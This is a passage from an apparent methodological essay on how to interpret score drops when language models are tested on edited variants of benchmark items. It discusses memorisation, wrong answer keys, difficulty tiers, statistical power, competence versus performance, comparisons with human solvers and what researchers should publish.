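| The original tests accept a quarter of wrong answers | f(1 − a) | 1.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 8% of the variants have a wrong key | e × a | 7.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| The variants need twice as many steps | a − a² | 4.8 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| The edit lowers log-odds by 0.8 | see above | 5.5 | 19.7 | 9.9 |
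| New wording helps as often as it hurts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The variants have a different mix of tiers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Memorisation and lenient tests both give credit for items that the model couldn't otherwise solve, so they predict the same pattern across tiers. Running stricter tests on the stored answers can distinguish them, because a memorised correct program would still pass. In practice, f varies with how nearly right the wrong answers are, and SWE-ABS found average drops of similar size on an easier and a harder coding benchmark.

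Wrong answer keys lower the score most where the model is usually right. Refusals and truncated answers follow the same formula if they affect a fixed share of questions, and so does an edit that causes errors in a fixed share of otherwise correct solutions. The quickest way to tell these causes apart is to read failures from the easy tier. With 8% of keys wrong, correct answers marked wrong make up 60% of the recorded mistakes in a tier where the model's true accuracy is 95%, but only 2% where it is 20%, so an auditor who reads only failures on hard items could easily miss the wrong keys.

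Extra steps and a general loss in log-odds both produce the largest gap at intermediate accuracy. With three noisy tiers, gaps of 24 and 16 points can't be reliably distinguished from gaps of 20 and 10. A rule that counts a question as correct only if the model answers two versions correctly produces a similar pattern. If errors are independent and accuracy on each version is a, the rule lowers the score by a − a², which is also largest at intermediate accuracy. Comparing the variants with unrelated questions of the same length helps to identify the effect of extra steps, and scoring the versions separately removes the effect of the rule.

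Typing errors and other damage to the text may act like a loss in the log-odds of a correct answer. Harmless rewording may instead change many individual answers without changing the average score in any tier. Most of these changes would be on items where the model is unsure, which tend to be in the medium tier, so researchers should count changed answers in that tier as well as measure the gap.

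Two causes can also combine to produce a constant gap, which neither produces alone. Suppose a model has memorised 8% of the originals, 8% of the variants have wrong keys, and the model's accuracy in a tier would otherwise be a. The gap is then 0.08(1 − a) + 0.08a, which is 8 points in every tier. This gap comes entirely from the benchmark and the training data, although it looks like a uniform weakness in the model.

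The formulas assume that memorised items, lenient tests and wrong answer keys are spread evenly across tiers, but in real benchmarks they often aren't. Famous hard problems appear on many web pages, and a program that generates variants has more chances to make mistakes on long problems.

### Program pairs at five ratings

PutnamGAP's rewrites lowered scores by roughly equal amounts on Easy, Medium and Hard problems, but few other studies compare originals and variants within each tier. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) does so for CETBench, in which a model decides whether two programs always give the same output. The programs are human-written solutions to contest problems. Some pairs are identical, some solve the same problem in different ways, some include one incorrect solution, and some solve different problems.

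The researchers applied one to five random edits to each pair. Half of the edited pairs kept the original relationship. For example, rewriting the condition `a < b` as `not (a >= b)` doesn't change what the program does. In the other half, at least one edit broke a program, for example by turning `a < b` into `a >= b`. The researchers ran the edited programs on test cases to confirm the effect.

They repeated the experiment with problems from the contest site Codeforces at five difficulty ratings, from 900 (simple) to 2200 (advanced). They report that the drop in accuracy stays constant across ratings and conclude that edits affect the models' reasoning similarly on basic and complex problems. The exception was GPT-4o, whose accuracy went up.

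Much of this pattern comes from the mix of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. Half of the original pairs are equivalent, but the edits make half of those non-equivalent, so only a quarter of the edited pairs are equivalent. A model that always answers "equivalent" therefore scores 50% on the original pairs and 25% on the edited ones at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B behaved almost exactly this way.

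Oza and colleagues knew about this shift and also calculated balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on equivalent pairs and accuracy on non-equivalent pairs. The table gives the gap in plain accuracy first, then the gap in balanced accuracy. A negative gap means the model did better on the edited pairs. Two published averages seem to repeat other entries, so the table uses values recalculated from the results for each kind of pair.

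| Rating | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 11.4 / 5.3 | 19.7 / 8.0 | 24.3 / 0.0 | −1.5 / −0.8 |
| 1200 | 13.5 / 5.6 | 20.6 / 3.7 | 24.0 / 0.1 | −5.3 / 0.0 |
| 1600 | 10.0 / 8.0 | 21.2 / 4.1 | 23.4 / −0.7 | −6.6 / 3.4 |
| 1900 | 12.7 / 5.4 | 20.5 / 3.9 | 24.0 / 0.4 | −3.7 / 0.4 |
| 2200 | 14.0 / 8.0 | 17.8 / −1.5 | 24.0 / −0.6 | −6.9 / 4.2 |

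DeepSeek-Coder's steady 24-point gap disappears when both answers count equally. Mistral's gap shrinks from about 20 points to 8 or less, and only Qwen keeps a gap of at least 5 points at every rating.

The shift also explains most of GPT-4o's apparent improvement. On harder problems, GPT-4o more often judged differently written programs to be non-equivalent. It recognised about 73% of equivalent but differently written pairs at a rating of 900, and only 10% at 2200. This bias lowers its score on the originals but raises it when three-quarters of the correct answers are "not equivalent". Oza and colleagues say that GPT-4o's balanced accuracy drops at every rating, but their figures show a slight rise at 900. Two newer models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.1, lost less than one point of balanced accuracy at that rating.

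Even the balanced figures are weak evidence that an edit harms easy and hard items equally. The ratings measure how hard it is to write a solution, which may have little to do with how hard it is to compare two finished programs. Qwen scored 80.6% on the original pairs at both 900 and 2200, and between 75% and 78% at the ratings in between. If a model is equally accurate in every tier, all the formulas in the table of causes predict a constant gap, so finding a constant gap doesn't help us choose among them.

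### Engineering problems and edited reasoning

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) gives a better view of what happens when problems become longer. The benchmark has 150 templates for engineering problems, such as calculating the volume of a chemical reactor, and each template generates 15 versions with different values. Experts classified 58 templates as Easy, 58 as Intermediate and 34 as Advanced, based on how many principles each one combines, how advanced the mathematics is and how long the chain of reasoning is.

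All 11 models, most of them from 2026, scored lower on Advanced problems than on Easy ones, by 0.6 to 18.1 points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the difference was significant only for gpt-oss-20b, the weakest model. A second kind of test gave a significant result for four models. The differences are small partly because the five leading models still scored 94% to 98% on the Advanced templates, which leaves little room for a drop.

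Solution length separated the models better than the experts' difficulty levels did. Each additional intermediate quantity in the reference solution raised the odds of a wrong answer by 21% (95% interval 9% to 33%), so four more roughly double the odds. If errors are rare and independent, lengthening a solution from four steps to eight would have about the same effect. But the trend was clear for only three of the 11 models individually.

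New wording seems to contribute little to the gap. When the researchers paraphrased 275 of the problems and kept every number, unit and symbol, no model's score changed significantly. For nine models, they could rule out a change of more than 5 points.

The kind of mistake changed with the level, too. Engineers read 137 wrong answers from four models and attributed most of them to calculation slips. Conceptual errors, such as using the wrong formula, were rarer on Easy problems than on the other two levels. A model can thus score similarly on two levels but fail for different reasons, which matters for identifying what it can't do.

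*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a larger effect of difficulty in experiments that insert errors into a model's written reasoning instead of editing the question. The original design changed numbers only in GSM8K, the easiest set, where the models ignored 94.5% of the inserted errors, so it was unclear whether changed numbers are easy to ignore or whether models ignore any error when the question is easy.

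The researchers therefore added wording changes to GSM8K and number changes to harder tasks. They fitted a regression to 28,584 altered solutions to predict whether the inserted error reached the final answer. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of what the regression explained, the kind of edit for 0.8%, and the combination of the two for the rest. But the four difficulty levels came from different task sets, so "difficulty" here includes anything else that differs between those sets. The result is still a good reason to be suspicious when one benchmark tries an edit on easy questions and another tries a different edit on hard ones. Severity levels can hide the same problem, as with the impossible questions at the top level of Golsefid's tests.

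### LiveCodeBench Pro

Splitting scores by difficulty tier can change how impressive a headline result looks, even when a benchmark has no augmented variants of its problems. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) responded to claims that language models had overtaken elite human programmers. They collected 584 contest problems as the contests took place, to reduce the chance that models had seen the solutions.

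A problem's rating is the rating of a contestant who would have an even chance of solving it. Easy problems are rated up to 2000, Medium problems up to 3000, and Hard problems above 3000. Over 99.9% of contestants can't solve the Hard ones. The table shows results for five models, each given one attempt per problem and no outside tools.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
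| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 |

All 20 models scored zero on the Hard tier. The best model's overall score could therefore be 83% if a benchmark included only Easy problems, 46% if all tiers counted equally, or 0% if it included only Hard problems. With ten attempts per problem, o4-mini at its medium setting rose from a rating of 1793 to 2334, but it still solved no Hard problem.

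The mix of Easy and Medium problems can also reverse a ranking. o3-mini did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Easy problems and worse on Medium ones. On a set with 60% Easy and 40% Medium problems, o3-mini would lead by 53.3% to 52.4%. With those shares swapped, Gemini would lead by 43.4% to 41.1%. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/71, which suggests about 71 problems per tier. The two models would then differ by only five Easy and six Medium problems, so neither lead is secure.

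Zheng and colleagues link the zeros to weak algorithmic reasoning. They compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating, and found 34 more errors of algorithmic logic in o3-mini's programs and 25 fewer errors of implementation. This supports their view of how the model differs from people. The zeros themselves add less, because they are close to what the overall ratings predict. On this rating scale, the chance that a contestant with rating r solves a problem with rating d is

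1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

The Elo formula is the Rasch model in other units, with each 400-point difference in rating multiplying the odds by ten. A contestant rated 2116 has a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and a smaller chance of solving anything harder. On a set of about 70 such problems, the most likely result is that the contestant solves none. The hard tier shows the limit of the language model's ability, but it is not evidence of an additional failure that begins at 3000.

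Later models have moved that limit. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that collects published scores, lists ratings of 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. By the same formula, a model rated 2887 has a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and a 3% chance of solving one rated 3500. Gemini 3.1 Pro should therefore solve some Hard problems, mostly near the bottom of the tier, although Codesota gives no results by tier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of its superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expect a score of at least 60% on the Hard tier by 2030.

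Comparisons between topics also need to account for difficulty. In LiveCodeBench Pro, problems about segment trees, a data structure for fast queries on ranges, have an average difficulty rating of 2629, while one-off puzzles average 1578. Plain accuracy could easily make a model look worse at segment trees just because those problems are harder. Zheng and colleagues therefore rated the models separately on each topic, and most were strong on segment trees and weak on one-off puzzles.

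### Small tiers and many comparisons

Dividing a benchmark into tiers leaves fewer items for each comparison. *MM-OptBench* has 26 kinds of problem, with ten tasks for each kind at each of three levels. At 50% accuracy, a score on ten tasks has a standard error of 16 points, so a score for one kind of problem at one level is nearly useless alone. Pooling all 26 kinds gives 260 tasks per level, which is enough to be informative. Six general-purpose models averaged 43.4% on the easy tasks and 15.9% on the hard ones.

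The number of items can also be misleading. CETBench has 4,800 test pairs at the 900 rating, but they come from only eight contest problems, so one unusual problem can affect hundreds of pairs. This may be why the share of equivalent pairs that GPT-4o recognized swung from 73% to 40%, 18%, 46% and 10% across successive ratings. Gull and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting each template as one observation, rather than counting each of its 15 versions separately.

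The difference between two tiers' gaps is noisier than either gap alone. If each gap has a standard error of 4 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the gaps would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Researchers need to test this difference directly. They sometimes conclude that the edit harms only hard items because the gap is significant in the hard tier and not in the easy tier, but the two gaps may be almost the same size.

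Testing many gaps also raises the chance of a false positive. With 11 models and three tiers, there are 33 gaps to test. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would be an 82% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Gull and colleagues used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of n p-values with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. With 33 tests, the first threshold is 0.0015. With only 30 or 40 items per tier, a gap will rarely meet that threshold unless it is very large. Researchers can keep more statistical power by choosing one comparison in advance, such as whether the gap grows steadily from easy to hard, and fitting a single trend to all the items instead of testing each tier separately.

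## Deciding whether a gap reflects a missing capability

Papers that find a large gap often conclude that the model lacks an ability its original score seemed to show. Written out, the argument is:

1. The variant needs the same capability as the original.
2. The model solved the original.
3. The model fails the variant.
4. So the model lacks the capability.

Line 1 holds only if the edit adds nothing else that could make the model fail. Critics reply that edits nearly always add something. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an extra clause gives the model more text to keep track of.

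Line 2 supports the conclusion only if the model solved the original by using the capability, and not by luck, from memory or because the tests were lenient. Even if it didn't use the capability, it may well lack it. If it recited 18 for the rolls item from memory, for example, it never showed that it could multiply and subtract. The gap then reflects an inflated original score, not harm done by the edit.

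Line 3 requires the model's answer to be marked wrong repeatedly against a correct answer key. Repetition matters because a model that solves a variant three times out of five will fail a single run 40% of the time.

Even if all three lines are true, the conclusion follows only if any solver with the capability would have passed the variant under the test conditions. This assumption fails for people, who sometimes misread questions they could have answered. The conclusion is also too broad for most gaps. A model that falls from 90% to 80% still solves four-fifths of the variants, so at most it uses the capability less reliably or lacks it for some kinds of item.

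### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, as psychologists already do to infants and animals.

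Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists used a test that didn't depend on hand control and found that babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, so they apparently expected unsupported things to fall. In another case, removing an obstacle strengthened the evidence that a competence was missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the competence and not just the vocal tract.

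Firestone writes mainly about image classifiers, and suggests three ways to make comparisons fair: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or fit the task to each. Some classifiers confidently label patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle, but they must pick from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such a list, they picked the classifier's label more often than chance would predict. Other differences remain even when the comparison is fair. Nine networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same did little better than guessing, although people find the task trivial.

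Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for language models as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They describe three things that can hide this capacity: a test that demands an unrelated skill, a limit on how much the model can compute before it answers, and interference from another process inside the model. For example, in small networks that learnt modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), answers memorised early in training kept lowering scores on new sums after the networks had formed a general method.

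Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the same sums into a story adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested open models on analogies, trick questions, word prediction and grammar, each in a more and a less demanding form. In the more demanding analogy test, the model had to write the answer; in the less demanding one, it only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others. Scores were lower on the more demanding forms, and the smallest and least trained models lost the most. A small model's failure on a demanding variant is therefore especially weak evidence of a missing capability.

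*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This distinction suits grammar, where a competent model should assign a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". It is harder to apply to a ten-step calculation, because the probability of the final answer depends on whether the model has worked through the steps.

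The distinction can also become an excuse, since people can blame any failure on some hidden obstacle. Anyone who defends a model this way should name the obstacle, so that others can remove it and see whether the failure goes away.

### The shuffled alphabet

One dispute about analogies involved this kind of test. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better on average than university students on most types of letter puzzle. In a simple puzzle, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to say what i j k l becomes (most people say i j k m). Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the puzzles with alphabets in which some letters had changed places or symbols had replaced the letters. The prompt showed the new alphabet. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while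 the three GPT models did worse with the altered ones. Over all alphabets, people solved 75.4% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45.2%.

Lewis and Mitchell hold that a solver with robust abstract reasoning should not decline much on such variants. On this view, success that depends on the familiar alphabet isn't robust abstract reasoning. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions in a list, which language models do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the positions of letters, it did about as well as people. They conclude that GPT-4 could already reason by analogy and had failed at counting.

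However, their experiment changed more than access to code. Without code, GPT-4 had to give only the answer, whereas with code it could also reason at length first. The version with code also used more random sampling and attempted 120 problems instead of 600, and the researchers reran it whenever it declined to answer. Testing GPT-4 with reasoning but no code would have shown whether counting was the obstacle.

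Lewis and Mitchell had some evidence against the counting explanation, because the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet. But naming one neighbour is easier than keeping track of a whole string, and their models also had to answer immediately.

Counting doesn't explain another of their results. In a puzzle with a three-by-three grid of digits, the solver has to work out the pattern and fill in a missing cell. When the missing cell could be anywhere instead of only at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could find the missing cell, since it located it correctly in all nine positions of a simple grid. Perhaps a model trained to continue text can treat the missing cell as the next item in a sequence only when it comes at the end. If so, the original layout gave GPT-4 help that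 people didn't need.

Whether an aid is small depends on what it leaves the solver to do. On the rolls item, a model with a calculator still has to work out that it should multiply the trays by the rolls and subtract the sales. The hint "multiply, then subtract" gives the model those steps, so success with the hint would show only that it can do arithmetic. By this standard, looking up letter positions is a fair aid in a test of analogies, because the model still has to find the rule. Webb and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument that GPT-4 could find such rules. But Lewis and Mitchell are right that its score with the ordinary alphabet poorly predicted how it would perform elsewhere without help, which is what most users need to know.

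### Checking for other causes, in order

The cheapest checks come first, and each later one is easier to interpret after the earlier ones.

**Reviewers should audit the variants and the grading** by reading a random sample without knowing which items the model failed. For *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 examples of each kind of edit on each benchmark. Three experts also labelled 35 examples of each of the edits most likely to damage a question, such as typing errors and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edited question kept all the crucial information. Even if an audit of 100 variants finds no faults, the fault rate could still be 3%. If the gap disappears when the faulty items are removed, as the distractor gap nearly did in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, it was an artefact. If the audit finds no faults, the variants may still be harder than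 the originals.

Each variant needs to be compared with its own original, and the originals need as many runs as the variants. Otherwise, the selection effect can look like a drop in score caused by the edit. Repeating the originals can't reveal memorisation, because a model can recite a memorised answer every time.

Besides comparing tiers, researchers can match difficulty by writing control items that share one feature of the variant. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) pairs each irrelevant clause with a filler clause that uses the same numbers but gives the solver no reason to calculate with them. A stricter filler has no digits. If accuracy falls equally with all three clauses, the extra text is the likely problem. If it falls only with the original clause, the model is probably doing an unnecessary calculation. To compare plain questions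 with longer, harder ones, the researchers padded the plain questions to a similar length. This changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so length alone could explain very little of the gap. If matching closes a gap, the variants were harder, but any gap that remains may still come from a feature that nobody matched.

**Fresh items can help estimate how much of the gap comes from memorisation.** Writers produce new originals in the benchmark's style, then variants of them. If the gap between originals and variants is 12 points on the published items and 5 on the fresh ones, memorisation probably explains about 7 points. If both gaps are 12, memorised items are an unlikely cause, although familiarity with the benchmark's style could still raise scores on both sets of originals.

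Researchers should vary one aid at a time and test it on both the originals and the variants. If code raises scores from 85% to 92% on the originals and from 60% to 67% on the variants, it helps in general, but the gap is still 25 points, so a lack of code doesn't explain it.

| Aid | What it suggests if the gap closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code | The model chose the right method and miscalculated, as Phi-2 did on GSM-Symbolic. | whether it can calculate without help |
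| More reasoning | The model had too little room to work out the answer. | whether it succeeds within the limits that users set |
| More samples | The model can reach the right answer, but not every time. | whether it can recognise which of its answers is right |
| Clearer format | The model misread the question, or the grader misread the answer. | whether the new format also contained a hint |

Of all the aids, extra samples give the results that are easiest to misread, because a model can succeed by guessing. Random guessing among four options finds the right answer at least once in ten tries 94% of the time, so the answers must be hard to guess. Every aid also needs to be compared with a plain retry, since a second attempt alone fixed about a quarter of the failures on renamed problems that Hao and colleagues retested.

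A failure may have two causes. Neither aid will then work alone, so researchers should try both together. If no reasonable aid or combination helps, the model is in Nim's position. Each plausible obstacle that researchers remove without fixing the failure strengthens the case for a missing capability, but can't prove it, because someone may still find an aid that works.

### An invented gap of 25 points

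Suppose a model scores 85% on an original benchmark and 60% on the augmented version. Auditors find that one variant in 13 has the wrong answer in its key. The variants also include more hard items than the originals, and the model does worse on new questions written to match the originals than on the published ones.

| Correction | Originals | Variants | Remaining gap | Points explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
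| None | 85% | 60% | 25 points | |
| Remove the faulty variants | 85% | 65% | 20 points | 5 |
| Weight the tiers as in the original | 85% | 73% | 12 points | 8 |
| Replace the published originals with fresh ones | 78% | 73% | 5 points | 7 |

The shares depend on the order of the corrections. If the researchers adjust the tiers before they remove the faulty variants, the variant score rises from 60% to 73 × 12/13 = 67.4%, and then to 73%. In that order, the harder mix accounts for 7.4 points and the faults for 5.6, because wrong keys lower the score more on an easier mix.

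The share of the gap attributed to each cause depends more on the order in which researchers remove the causes when both give credit for the same items. For example, a model that would solve 60% of a coding benchmark without memorisation or lenient tests scores 77.5% if it has memorised a quarter of the tasks and the tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. Removing either cause first lowers the score by 7.5 points, and then removing the other lowers it by 10. Researchers can publish the results for both orders, or the average of 8.75 points for each cause.

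The 5 points left over in the main example may not be a capability gap. If the raw gap and the three corrections each have an independent standard error of 2 points, the remainder has a standard error of 4, so its true value could easily be zero. The remainder also includes unmeasured effects, such as those of truncated answers, sensitivity to wording and differences in difficulty within a tier.

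The corrections may also have removed part of a real capability gap. If the researchers assign tiers by the success rates of other language models, and all those models share a weakness, the variants that expose it will be rated harder. Some of the 8 points attributed to the harder mix would then come from the weakness the researchers were looking for. The remaining 5 points are an average, and could all come from a tenth of the variants, on which accuracy is 50 points lower. Those variants would be the best place to try the aids.

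### How much people lose

Human scores can show whether a variant is harder for everyone or only for models, but the evidence on how irrelevant information affects people is mixed. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) cites psychological studies in which it made some children, and even adults, solve fewer problems. According to the review *Word problems*, students make such mistakes because they think they should use every number in the text. But *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* found that irrelevant numbers made no significant difference to pupils in grades 3 to 6. In the same study, a second arithmetic step cut the odds of a correct answer by about 60%. The evidence that extra steps make problems harder for people is therefore stronger than the evidence that distractors do, at least at that age.

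Wording affects adults' performance too. Daroczy, Meurers and colleagues (2020) report in *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* that the effect of wording on word problems depends on the arithmetic, so a rewording that is harmless with easy numbers may hurt performance with hard ones. Sentence structure can have a far larger effect. In "While the cook stirred the soup boiled over", readers tend to assume at first that the cook stirred the soup. In a 2025 study of such "garden-path" sentences, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, people answered 95.4% of simple questions correctly but only 37.0% of those aimed at the misleading part, a gap that doesn't mean they couldn't read English.

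*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) rewrote trick problems about people working together as problems about people walking together. More workers produce more, but walking somewhere takes the same time however many people go together. The new problems were easier for people and harder for the models, and 52.8% of the models' wrong answers still used the number of people in the calculation. General difficulty can't explain that result, so it is better evidence of a weakness in those models than a lower score alone.

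A fair comparison needs people of suitable ability who each see only one version of an item. It also needs equivalent instructions and examples for people and models, which studies often lack. Lewis and Mitchell showed their participants a worked example but gave the models none. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar mismatch in a study where people received training and feedback, then beat models at long, nested sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still warns against such uneven conditions.

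Researchers should also judge human and model mistakes by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a bias towards demanding near-perfect scores from models while excusing human errors as slips. The change in score between versions of a test is more informative than the score on either version. In the grid puzzle, people gained 5.6 points when the missing cell moved, while GPT-4 lost 33.3, although GPT-4 had started ahead. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives general guidance on measuring human performance for such comparisons.

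### What to publish

Readers can check a claim about a missing capability only if they can redo the comparison. A report on an augmented benchmark should therefore include:

- each variant with its original, the kind of edit, its difficulty tier and the method of assigning tiers
- every response from every run, with the model version, provider, prompt, settings and token limit
- the number of items lost and gained, with a standard error that treats variants of one original as a cluster
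- the shares of refusals, truncated answers and unreadable answers, separately for originals and variants
- the size of the audit, how the reviewers chose the items, what faults they found, and the scores with and without the faulty items
- average accuracy alongside any stricter score
- results on repeated originals, matched controls and fresh items
- every aid the researchers tried, including those that didn't help, and its effect on the originals
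- the number of people tested, how the researchers recruited and instructed them, and whose answers they excluded
- the order of any corrections and the uncertainty of the remainder

Published items can leak, so researchers can release most of them and keep a random sample private. They can then test whether later models do better on the public items than on the private ones.
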